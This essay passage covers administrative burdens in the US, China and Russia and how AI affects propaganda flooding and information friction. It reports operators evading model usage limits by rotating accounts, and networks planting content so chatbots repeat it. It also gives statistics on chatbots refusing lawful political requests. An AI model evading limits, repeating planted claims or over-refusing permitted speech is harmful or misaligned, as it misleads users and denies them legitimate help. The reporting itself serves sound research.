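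Nearly everyone entitled to Social Security, the American state pension, receives it. Only about two-thirds of those entitled to food stamps receive them, and 50 to 70 percent of those entitled to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, are enrolled. Moynihan and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the checks that separate poor applicants from others. In one survey, though, 27 percent of those who probably qualified for food stamps but didn't receive them said they would not apply, often because they disliked depending on the government.

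People also miss out because they don't know what is available to them. Another survey found that 43 percent of people eligible for a tax credit for low earners had never heard of it. In an experiment, low-income students who received information about suitable colleges and their real cost, along with vouchers for free applications, were 46 percent more likely than a control group to attend a selective college.

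### A monthly report in Arkansas

In June 2018 Arkansas became the first American state to make work a condition of Medicaid. The rule applied to people aged 30 to 49. Unless they were exempt, they had to spend 80 hours a month on work or similar activities, such as training, and report it online. Anyone who failed to do this for three months in a year lost coverage.

Consider a woman of 35 who works 30 hours a week in a shop. She works about 130 hours a month, so she easily meets the requirement. A telephone survey in late 2018 by Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, shows where she might still drop out:

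1. She has to hear about the rule. The state sent letters and fliers, but 32.9 percent of covered people in her age group said they had heard nothing.
2. She has to realise that it applies to her. Among people her age who had this coverage or no insurance, 44.2 percent were unsure and only 21.8 percent thought it did.
3. She has to report every month. Only 49.3 percent of those whom the state had told to report were doing so regularly.
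4. She has to know that her job counts. The most common reason for not reporting, given by 40.4 percent, was a belief that they didn't meet the requirement. Judging by their other answers, all 22 people who gave this reason did meet it.

Other people lacked internet access (32.3 percent) or found the reporting confusing (17.8 percent). These percentages describe different groups, so multiplying them won't give the share who got through. The last step is also based on few people, since 22 respondents were 40.4 percent of those who weren't reporting, which implies a group of only about 54.

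Sommers and colleagues estimated the effect on coverage from a survey of 5,955 low-income adults in Arkansas and three other southern states, about half interviewed in 2016 and half in 2018. The table shows the percentage who had Medicaid or the subsidised private insurance that Arkansas used in its place.

| Group | 2016 | 2018 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, aged 30–49 (subject to the rule) | 70.5 | 63.7 | −6.8 |
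| Arkansas, other ages | 51.8 | 55.7 | +3.9 |
| Other states, aged 30–49 | 59.0 | 60.4 | +1.4 |
| Other states, other ages | 46.2 | 44.9 | −1.3 |

In Arkansas, coverage in the group subject to the rule fell 10.7 points relative to other ages, while coverage in the same age group rose 2.7 points in the other states. The difference is 13.4 points, or 13.2 after adjusting for factors such as education and sex. This method removes trends that affected all four states and anything that affected all ages in Arkansas. Only about half of the estimate is an observed fall in Arkansas. The rest depends on the assumption that coverage would otherwise have risen. The 95 percent confidence interval is also wide, from 3.2 to 23.3 points.

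Nearly 97 percent of the target group already met the requirement or should have been exempt. If the rule had removed only people who failed to meet it, coverage should have fallen by less than 4 points. The low end of the interval fits that, but the best estimate is more than three times as high, and half the people told to report didn't. Most of those who lost coverage therefore probably qualified for it. The share of people with no insurance at all rose by an estimated 7.1 points, and employment didn't change significantly.

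A federal judge halted the programme in March 2019, after more than 18,000 people had lost coverage. A later study by the Urban Institute, a think tank, also found no gain in employment, according to Healthcare Brew's *Arkansas Medicaid work requirement increased uninsured population, hurt employment* (2025). Another think tank, Paragon Health Institute (2025), used hospital records to compare adults subject to the rule with adults exempt because of their age, and found no detectable effect on preventable hospital stays or emergency visits. This is a good reason to doubt claims that the rule quickly damaged people's health, but it doesn't contradict the finding that eligible people lost their insurance.

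A new federal law will extend Medicaid work requirements across the country in 2027. The Urban Institute projects that between 4.9 and 10.1 million people could lose coverage by 2028, depending on how strictly states enforce the rules, as KTLO reported in *Arkansas, Missouri Medicaid rolls could shrink under new work rules* (2026). That would include 19 to 37 percent of those who already work. States that check employment records themselves could spare many people the paperwork.

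### Registering to vote

Voting procedures can directly change who governs, unlike the loss of insurance. Moynihan and colleagues cite research showing that turnout is 3 to 7 percent higher in American states that let people register on election day than in those that require it weeks earlier. An early deadline excludes people who become interested only in the last days of a campaign. This evidence is weaker than the Arkansas study, because states that make registration easy may also have people who are more eager to vote.

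American officials also once used literacy tests to keep people from voting, and applied them along racial lines. A test that looks neutral can still exclude one group if the examiner decides who has to take it and who passes.

### Red codes for bank customers

In April 2022, four rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan stopped paying cash to customers. Hundreds of thousands of people lost access to about 40 billion yuan ($5.8 billion), according to Central Banking's *Chinese authorities arrest 234 suspects linked to Henan banking scandal*. Some travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. In June, many of them found the health codes on their phones had turned red.

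During the pandemic, people in China needed a green code to enter public places. The Shanghai news site Sixth Tone reported that red codes were only for people infected with the coronavirus and their close contacts. Two depositors told the site that only their own codes had changed, although their relatives had made the same journey with them.

The city's Communist Party discipline commission soon confirmed the depositors' suspicions. Officials had given red codes to 1,317 of them, only 446 of whom were in Zhengzhou. Those responsible were in charge of "social control" in the city's Covid task force, Phoebe Zhang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Two senior officials had made the decision and three others had carried it out, according to SHINE's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*. The authorities punished all five. Even the state-run China Daily, in *Culprits punished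 in Henan health code scandal*, gave the motive as "non-epidemic reasons".

Some depositors' codes turned red again in July, weeks after the punishments, as Feng reported in *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (2022). An official on the city's hotline acknowledged that depositors had complained, but it is unclear whether anyone changed the codes deliberately this time.

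Hundreds of people protested in Zhengzhou anyway, outside a branch of the central bank. The local authorities put down the protest amid violent clashes, and the next day they promised to start repaying customers with less than 50,000 yuan (about $7,440), according to Central Banking's *Chinese authorities step in amid banking crisis in Henan*. If there were 200,000 to a million depositors, they had 40,000 to 200,000 yuan at stake on average, a strong reason to keep trying. The codes may have kept other people at home, but nobody has measured how many.

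A red code was close to a travel ban, and no official had to ban the protest. China ended its zero-Covid policy in December 2022, so people no longer need a green code to move around. By January 2023 the banks were repaying customers who had deposited more than 500,000 yuan online, while those who had opened accounts in person were still waiting, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan's Embattled Village Banks Start Repaying Big Depositors* (2023).

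### Russia's call-up register

When Russia mobilised men for the war in Ukraine in 2022, a man could avoid the army by leaving the country or by ignoring the summons and risking a fine of 3,000 rubles, as Meduza explained in *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as 'nonsense'* (2026). The authorities also had to deliver each summons in person, which men could make harder by not answering the door.

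A law of April 2023 closed most of these gaps by creating an electronic register of men liable for service, which became fully operational in May 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Fully Launches Digital Call-Up System* (2025). *Delivery of conscription summonses*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), describes how it works. From the day an enlistment office posts a summons in the register, the man may not leave Russia. Seven days later the law treats the summons as delivered, whether or not he has opened it. If he still hasn't appeared 20 days after the date on the summons, he may not drive, take out a loan, register property or a vehicle, or set up as a sole trader.

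The register combines friction with an outright prohibition, the exit ban, and with later restrictions that are punishments. Ignoring a mobilisation summons is still not a crime. The register puts pressure on a man mainly by making ordinary life difficult until he turns up, without the police having to find him first.

At first, many of these restrictions were not enforced. Meduza's *Russia's conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025) describes a Russian living abroad who received notice of restrictions in November 2025 but could still take out loans. By March 2026, lawyers were hearing more often from men whom officials had refused driving licences or property transfers. Other agencies had begun to receive the register's entries and act on them, according to Meduza's *Russia has shifted to a year-round conscription system* (2026). Enlistment offices had also begun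 working all year, and any notice, even a request to update personal details, now triggers the exit ban.

Conscripts still can't predict whether border guards will let them leave Russia. Between August 18 and 31, 2026, 73 conscripts who had tried to leave contacted the rights project Idite Lesom ("Get Lost"). Fifty had got out and 23 had not, according to The Moscow Times' *Призывники стали жаловаться на невозможность выехать из России* (2026). The failure rate of almost a third is probably higher than usual, because a man whom border guards turn back has more reason to contact a rights group. One conscript checked the register before a flight to Yerevan and found no ban, but border guards stopped him, and the ban appeared in the register a few minutes later. Another crossed into Kazakhstan by land although the register showed a ban. Men who are free to leave may stay at home because they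 can't be sure that they are free to.

The restrictions have also spread to other procedures. A 25-year-old applied for a foreign passport and two weeks later got a refusal citing an enlistment office's exit ban (The Moscow Times, *Россиянам начали отказывать в выдаче загранпаспортов из-за ограничений военкоматов*, 2026). Challenging a decision has become harder too. Rights groups told Meduza that some notaries have refused to certify the papers that let someone else represent a conscript at the enlistment office unless he proves he has no pending summons (*Some Russian notaries won't certify powers of attorney for draft-age men*, 2026). It is unclear whether anyone ordered the notaries to do this.

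### Purpose and neglect

Most burdens have ordinary causes. A benefit office has to check claims to avoid paying fraudulent ones, and if it has only two clerks, applicants will have to wait. Sunstein accepts that friction can protect a programme from abuse, and Moynihan and colleagues write that burdens often serve legitimate purposes. The stated aims of the Medicaid rule were better health and less poverty. Its supporters may have believed in those aims and failed to foresee how many working people would have trouble with a web form.

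Selective application, timing and internal documents can show that a procedure has a political purpose. In Zhengzhou, all three pointed to one. The relatives' codes stayed green, depositors' codes changed as they tried to reach the city, and a party investigation named the officials who gave the order. Such a complete record is rare, and this one exists partly because the victims complained publicly and the misuse embarrassed the authorities.

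Timing alone is weaker evidence of intent. Moynihan and colleagues found that the burden of getting Medicaid in Wisconsin changed under three successive governors to match each one's political views. This pattern is unlikely to be an accident, but a governor who promised stricter checks and then introduced them has no hidden purpose. Repeating a rule after its effects are known is stronger evidence. The lawmakers who extended work requirements nationwide could have read the Arkansas results, so they at least accepted the risk of similar losses of coverage, though they may sincerely have thought the requirements were worth that risk.

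Russian law openly describes the register's restrictions as measures to make men answer a summons. The complaints come from men of military age in general, which suggests broad enforcement of the draft more than a campaign against the government's critics. But the register can also be used selectively. Meduza describes an investigation by the news outlet iStories, based on a cyberattack on the register's developer, which found that someone could quietly delete chosen men's records and cancel their summonses. It is not known whom this protects. Officials who can exempt their friends this way might also be able to single out opponents for a summons.

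A burden can shift power even if nobody intended it to. Suppose two parties have 1,000 supporters each, and a registration deadline keeps 5 percent of one party's supporters and 15 percent of the other's from voting. The first party wins by 950 votes to 850, whether its leaders chose the deadline for that reason or a clerk set it decades ago. A mistake can also stop someone as an order would. In September 2026 a Russian reservist couldn't leave the country because the register showed the wrong status for a summons, according to the Ukrainian news agency УНН in *В России начали ограничивать выезд запасников за границу по решениям военкоматов* (2026).

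But neglect is less precise than a deliberate burden. The officials in Zhengzhou could pick out 1,317 people, while a badly designed procedure deters whoever has the least time, money or schooling. In Arkansas, men and people who hadn't finished high school were less likely to know about the rule. Leaving a procedure like this in place hurts the government if most of the people it deters are supporters, and helps the government if most are opponents. When it helps, the government can benefit by doing nothing, so there is no order for anyone to leak.

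## How AI changes flooding

Flooding takes more work than leaving a bad procedure in place. In Zhanggong, staff at more than 200 government offices wrote the propaganda office's posts themselves. A full campaign also needs accounts to publish from, a way to reach readers, changes to the posts when readers don't respond, and a way to measure whether it worked. With AI, the writing takes almost no work, but AI has helped less with these other tasks.

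### The price of text

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which produce text in small pieces called tokens. Companies that sell access to these models charge by the token. An English word takes slightly more than one token on average, so a short post takes about 60. King and colleagues estimated that the Chinese government writes 448 million posts a year. To write them all, a model would have to produce

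448 million × 60 = 26.9 billion tokens.

The AI company Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens of output for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, when it was released in October 2025. At that price, generating a year's posts would cost about $134,000, or three hundredths of a cent each. The corrected total of 328 million posts would cost about $98,000. Instructions to the model cost extra, but one set can produce many posts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator in Kenya who asked for exactly 50 at a time.

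Suppose a person takes two minutes to write a post and earns $5 an hour. Writing the 448 million posts would take nearly 15 million hours, a year's work for about 7,500 full-time staff. It would cost about $75 million, more than 500 times as much as using the model.

China would benefit less than this suggests, because the writers in Zhanggong were already on the government's payroll and a large state can easily afford $75 million. Smaller groups gain more. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, who drafted proposals for political campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. Less than a quarter of that would pay for as many AI-written posts as King and colleagues attribute to the whole Chinese government.

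Operators can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where no company can cut them off. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which small open-weight models made it faster and cheaper to write short political posts in the voice of an invented person.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

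Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia that adopted AI tools in September 2023. They compared nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the change. The site's output roughly doubled and covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment with 880 Americans, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones.

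This evidence comes from one site, with no similar site that went without AI for comparison. The owners may have increased their budget at the same time. War broke out in Gaza the month after the site adopted AI, which gave any political site more to write about. The survey could also have missed a modest loss of persuasiveness, because a simple comparison between two groups of 440 people has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points.

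Doubling the number of articles is a small increase if the cost of text fell as steeply as the calculation suggests. The owners may not have wanted more articles, or something other than writing may have limited how many they could publish. The study measured what the site published and how people reacted when researchers showed it to them, but not how many people found the site on their own.

### Accounts, readers and feedback

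A model can invent a fake account's name, photograph and life story, and write software to run the account. According to Anthropic, an Istanbul technology company used Claude to build software that managed about a thousand fake accounts on X, mainly to influence politics in Malaysia. The software made each account behave normally for a while before using it, and kept changing the account's internet address. But platforms can quickly remove accounts that took weeks to prepare. OpenAI reports that a Chinese operator recorded the removal of almost 200 of one campaign's accounts within days.

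Influence operations can create accounts more easily than they can attract readers. OpenAI found that some posts by a Russia-linked operation got tens of thousands of views while others from the same AI-generated batch got almost none, apparently because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular. Among the nine influence operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, the ones that reached the most real people distributed their material through state media. In the Central African Republic, for example, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare daily material for a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had created.

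AI can rewrite an unsuccessful post in seconds, but if nobody saw the post, there is no reaction to guide the rewrite. Success is also hard to measure without real reactions. The Malaysian platform's dashboards counted likes and views, but its own fake accounts produced many of them, so a client who saw only the dashboards could easily mistake fake engagement for popularity. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account.

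The bottleneck is therefore distribution. A ruler who already controls broadcasters and popular news sites has an audience for whatever a model writes, while a newcomer with the same model has to find one.

### Large campaigns, small audiences

Threat reports from AI companies show how much operators produced and, less reliably, how far it spread.

| Operator | Output | Known reach | Reported by |
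|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Little visible engagement | Anthropic |
| Istanbul technology company | About 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site | No evidence of spread to real communities | Anthropic |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories | Videos on several channels, no evidence of a wider audience | Anthropic |
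| Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts and posts | Daily radio broadcasts and local news outlets | Anthropic |
| Unit linked to Chinese law enforcement | More than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms | Fewer than 150 posts with over 300 shares or comments | OpenAI |

The French agency's customers seem to have had different aims, since its sites took opposite political positions in different countries. The person in Bangladesh wrote a program that requested invented news in fixed batches and rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits. One person could therefore run an operation that might once have needed a small newsroom.

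The Chinese figures come from a user who asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports. The user wrote that 300 people in one province worked on such operations, with similar teams elsewhere, and that they used Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI couldn't verify everything in the reports, but it found online activity that matched several of the claims. The staffing suggests that operators with access to AI still rely on many people.

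These reports probably leave out some of the most successful campaigns. A company can most easily catch operators who use its own models, and Anthropic sometimes bans them before they have built an audience. A careful operator with an open-weight model may never appear in such a report.

The number of accounts can also overstate an operation's influence. In 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. Only about 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, according to DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, but some politicians talked as if all 200,000 had been stirring up opposition to data centres. Darren Linvill, who also studied Storm-1516, reconstructed some of the activity and found that it had essentially no audience. Some of the accounts may belong to a network that OpenAI had already described in *PRC-linked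 influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). X hasn't explained what the other roughly 199,800 accounts were doing.

### AI swarms

Most of these operations use AI as a fast writer or programmer under human direction. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in the journal *Science*, warn of something more independent. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks by themselves, with five features:

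1. The agents have lasting identities and memories.
2. They work towards shared goals but vary their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond.
4. They need little human supervision.
5. They can operate on several platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts were often detectable because they posted the same text at the same time. A swarm could avoid this pattern by giving each agent its own slang, interests and working hours. It could also join small communities and take part in them for months before raising a political subject.

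Schroeder and colleagues worry most about "synthetic consensus", a false impression that many independent people agree. Suppose a woman thinks a rumour about her mayor is as likely to be true as false, and that a neighbour is twice as likely to repeat it if it is true as if it is false. One neighbour's post should raise her odds to 2 to 1, and five independent posts should raise them to 32 to 1, or about 97 percent. But if one operator runs all five accounts and would have spread the rumour whether or not it was true, the posts are not evidence and her odds should stay even.

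People pay attention to what others seem to believe, even though they don't calculate like this. A swarm can exploit that without a brilliant argument by using several accounts that seem unconnected, in places where its target is likely to see them.

The paper presents these harms as conditional forecasts. It forecasts that swarms may run millions of small experiments to find which messages work best, but this seems doubtful for campaigns with few readers. Suppose 1 percent of readers share one version of a post and 1.2 percent share another. A standard test needs about 44,000 readers for each version to detect that difference reliably, so a million such tests would need almost 90 billion views. Larger differences are easier to detect, and a swarm could use more efficient methods, but it would still need real readers to learn from.

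In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* concluded that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. It predicted that mixed teams of people and AI would come first, because people supply local knowledge, judgement and access to platforms.

Some of the five features have already appeared in real campaigns. In September, American officials and security researchers described operations by Iran, China and groups in Israel in which hundreds of AI agents opened fake accounts and filled them with false posts, with little human involvement. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a *New York Times* article, reports that AI handled every stage of these campaigns but that they were crude. The campaigns seem to have had shared goals, independence and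 a range of platforms, but it is harder to establish whether they had lasting memory or adapted in real time.

According to Anthropic, operators of a network linked to the Iranian opposition group Mojahedin-e-Khalq had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and chat with his contacts. The AI agents kept instructions in long-term memory files, but a committee of people approved the network's content.

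Leaked documents suggest that the Chinese company GoLaxy created fake personas that adapt to their audience and used them in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reports that the company denies this and that Axios could not verify the documents.

### Writing for chatbots

A flood of claims can also reach people without attracting any followers if a chatbot repeats them. Companies train language models on text from the web, so an operator who publishes the same claim on hundreds of sites may get it into the next model. Schroeder and colleagues point to Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of domains. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests that the operators publish mainly for the programs that collect training data.

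The other, faster way is to flood the search results that chatbots draw on. Many chatbots search the web before answering and rely on a handful of pages. On a well-covered subject, most of those pages will come from established sources. But if someone asks about an obscure official or a mining contract, there may be only three genuine articles, and 30 fake ones could easily outnumber them in the results.

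*Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, August 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank set up by a marketing firm working for Israel's government. In just over a week, the firm used it to publish more than 100 unsigned reports, apparently to sway the answers that search engines and AI assistants give. A chatbot can draw on whichever report matches a user's question, so the reports could affect its answers even if no person reads them all.

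Google's and Microsoft's AI tools have also repeated falsehoods from a video with links to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The video appeared on October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, and falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The case shows that chatbots can spread a planted story, but not how often they do so or how many voters saw those answers. It is still worrying because people who distrust an anonymous account may trust a chatbot that repeats the account's claims.

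### Flooding official channels

Public agencies have to deal with what people send them, so a flood can bury real messages there even if nobody outside the agency ever reads it. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, call this threat model "congested bureaucracy". It has five steps:

1. Writing a comment, an appeal or a request for records takes effort, which keeps the number of submissions within what staff can handle.
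2. AI lets one person send thousands of different and plausible submissions at almost no cost.
3. Many agencies have a legal duty to process each one, so queues grow.
4. Agencies protect themselves with filters, more complicated forms or fees for faster service.
5. People with little time or money give up, while organised interests keep their access.

The submissions can all be polite, lawful and even true, so a model that refuses to write lies or abuse would do little to prevent flooding.

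Floods of this kind predate capable AI. After the 2020 American election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff from running elections to searching for documents. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal "net neutrality" rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student had sent under invented names.

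In 2019 the Harvard student Max Weiss tried the same thing with an early language model, GPT-2, submitting 1,001 machine-written comments to a federal website about a proposed change to Medicaid in Idaho. They made up more than half of all comments received, and people in a follow-up test couldn't reliably tell them from real ones. Weiss told the government and withdrew them. These cases show that an outsider can fill an official channel, but not that doing so changes the decision. Officials are supposed to weigh the arguments in comments rather than count the comments, so a million copies of one argument should carry no more weight than a single copy.

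Fake complaints may do more harm through the delay they cause than through what they argue. Suppose an agency receives 250 real complaints a day and has staff to read 300. If someone adds 2,000 fake ones a day, the backlog grows by 1,950 a day, and after 30 days the agency has almost 200 days of reading to do. If it buys a filter that catches 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the real complaints, about 338 complaints a day still get through, more than the staff can read, and 12 or 13 people with real complaints are turned away every day. A stricter filter would shorten the queue but turn away more people with real complaints.

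The agency could also use AI to read every complaint. That would solve the capacity problem, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that whoever designs such a system decides which complaints a human sees. An official who dislikes scrutiny might welcome the flood because it gives them a respectable reason to limit complaints or stop answering them. This last part is a forecast, and there is no documented case of an agency closing a complaint channel because of AI.

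Political operators have also considered using official channels. The Chinese user whose reports OpenAI read had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, which included posing as foreign residents and sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts. ChatGPT refused. The campaign apparently went ahead without it, but there is no evidence that anyone sent the complaints.

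The same user described an attack on Hui Bo, a Chinese critic with about 11,000 followers on X, through the platform's complaints system. Operators said they had insulted him until he argued back, then filed thousands of reports accusing him of breaking X's rules. They also said they had created dozens of accounts that looked like his. OpenAI couldn't confirm that they had sent the reports, but in November 2025 X was restricting Hui's account, and a search for his name returned imitations at the top, so someone looking for him would have had to work out which account was real.

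### What low engagement proves

Many researchers doubt that AI has made influence operations much more effective. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the analysis company Graphika, reviewed well-documented campaigns and found that AI had made them faster and larger but still low in quality. Some fake news sites published the instructions given to the model along with the article. Judging by engagement, few of the campaigns reached many real people.

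Earlier campaigns, in which people did most of the writing, also struggled. DiResta helped analyse six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 American midterm elections. About 84 percent of their 705,864 tweets got no likes. In 2016, 1 percent of Twitter users saw 70 percent of what Russia's Internet Research Agency posted, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026) still treats it as an open question whether such campaigns influence public opinion, even though AI can improve the quantity and quality of their material.

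When hundreds of thousands of posts get no response, they probably haven't persuaded many people. To change someone's mind, a post has to hold their attention and seem believable, and people who find a post convincing will sometimes like or share it.

Dilution depends less on readers' reactions than persuasion does, so likes don't measure its effects. A fake account at the top of a search for Hui Bo makes genuine results harder to find even if nobody likes its posts. A fake complaint uses up a clerk's time, and a fake report can displace a genuine one in a chatbot's search.

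Shadow Play, a pro-China network on YouTube, shows how the two standards differ. Its videos got 120 million views but few genuine comments, which Sadek and Fulde-Hardy treat as a failure to engage people. But if the views were real, millions of people watched those videos when they could have spent the time on something else. If the network bought the views or bots produced them, the videos didn't distract anyone.

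Posts that nobody sees can't persuade anyone or draw attention away from other posts. The campaign against Takaichi put videos on YouTube that had at most four views a month later.

Ranking determines how often this happens. The dilution formula assumed that a site shows every post equally often. If it shows genuine posts at rate a and flood posts at rate b, the genuine share of what readers see is

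a · n / (a · n + b · m),

where n is the number of genuine posts and m the number of flood posts. Suppose there are 100 genuine posts and 900 fake ones. If the site treats them all alike, 10 percent of what readers see is genuine. If it shows unpopular posts a hundredth as often and all the fakes are unpopular, the genuine share is about 92 percent. The operator could publish ten times as many fakes and genuine posts would still make up more than half.

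Flooding with AI-written text should therefore work best where every item gets equal treatment, as in a complaints office or a list of the newest comments, and worst on sites that rank posts by popularity. This prediction follows from the arithmetic. The threat reports don't test it, because they count posts and reactions and don't estimate what readers would have seen without the flood.

Stronger ranking could also make it harder for ordinary people to be heard. Schroeder and colleagues expect that if machine-written posts fill up feeds, platforms and users will rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. That would put ordinary people at a disadvantage even if nobody believed the machine-written posts. A government that controls a platform doesn't have to wait for this, because it can decide how posts are ranked.

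## How AI changes friction

A platform that ranks posts still shows readers many of them, while a chatbot usually gives one answer. Whoever controls the chatbot can make information harder to reach by having it refuse a question, answer vaguely or leave something out. The user can still look elsewhere, but that takes time and effort, so an unhelpful answer is a form of friction.

### Chatbots that refuse

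China regulates chatbots much as it regulates social media, by making companies responsible for the content. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering a chatbot to the public, and the chatbot's answers must uphold "core socialist values".

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 percent (ChatGLM) and 60 percent (BaiChuan) of the time, while none of the five foreign models refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology was not the main cause. ChatGLM was the only Chinese model tested that came out before the rules took effect. Its low refusal rate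 fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, but its academic origins might also explain it.

DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models. One Chinese model described the dissident Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A user who believed this would have no reason to keep looking. But the errors are weaker evidence of censorship than the refusals, because language models also make things up for reasons unrelated to censorship, and two of the Chinese models were wrong no more often than the foreign ones.

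*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test of ten models, most of them newer. The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and varied one feature at a time. They set the same request in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place by changing only the names of the cities and the government. They also varied whether the activity supported or opposed the government, and whether it involved expressing an opinion or organising other people. The table shows the percentage of English requests that each group of models refused.

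| Models | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place | Organising others | Expressing an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| Four American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

The Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the petition was in a Chinese city, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. The Chinese models even refused 54 percent of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 24 percent of requests to express support. King, Pan and Roberts found that the censors of Chinese social media also target organising more than opinion.

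The models were less selective than those censors, however, and refused 42 percent of requests that only criticised the government. When Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four did so without refusing, and they correctly labelled 95 percent of the plain criticism. The refusals therefore can't be explained by the models failing to tell criticism from organising.

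These results show only how Chinese models treat China, not how strict they are about politics in general. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the gap between Chinese and American models was larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. They estimated a difference of 18 percentage points, but it could easily have arisen by chance, and it disappeared when they left out two permissive American models.

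In Chinese, the models' gap between requests about China and requests about a foreign country shrank from 62 points to about 20. But deflections, such as sending the user to official channels or giving a heavily qualified reply, rose from 2 percent of political answers to 23 percent. An auditor who counted only refusals would miss these deflections. Liu and colleagues also found that rewording a refused request often produced an answer, so the refusals work more like friction than a ban.

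### Refusals outside China

American companies' models can also make it harder to criticise foreign governments. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies with seven kinds of prompt about leaders and institutions in ten places. It sent all the prompts in English from an internet address in Australia. Two kinds asked for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models refused 34 percent of these requests when they concerned Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey, which punish such criticism, and 14 percent when they concerned Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom or the United States.

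Refusal rates varied widely between models. A version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet refused 59 percent of requests about the restrictive countries and 16 percent of the others. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 percent of the first group and none of the second, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 24 and 23 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast never refused. Claude Sonnet refused all five requests for a flyer against China's leader, Xi Jinping, sometimes on the grounds that it could not target any political leader, but it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump.

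The Board could not determine the cause. Some of the refusals may have been meant to protect the user, since someone who hands out a flyer against the king in Thailand may go to prison. The flyer prompt mentioned a protest in the country concerned, and the models refused flyers more often than limericks. But protecting users can't explain why Taiwan, where such criticism is legal, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Refusing also doesn't help a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants to protest against events in China, an example from the Associated Press story *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026).

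For most users outside China, a refusal is a minor obstacle. Someone who gets a refusal from Claude can ask Grok a minute later, unless she is using a product built on a single model. Refusals are also rare on ordinary subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found rates between 1.2 and 3.9 percent for several GPT and DeepSeek models on material from Wikipedia. In China, though, every approved chatbot has passed the same kind of assessment, and reaching a foreign one usually takes a VPN.

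A vague or false answer may deter people better than a refusal does. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 people were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate. The experiment did not test whether people gave up looking, but it suggests that a company that has to please both a censor and its customers has a reason to deflect rather than refuse. Deflecting also avoids the curiosity that Roberts's students in Beijing showed when they reached the error page for a deleted post.

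### State media in the training data

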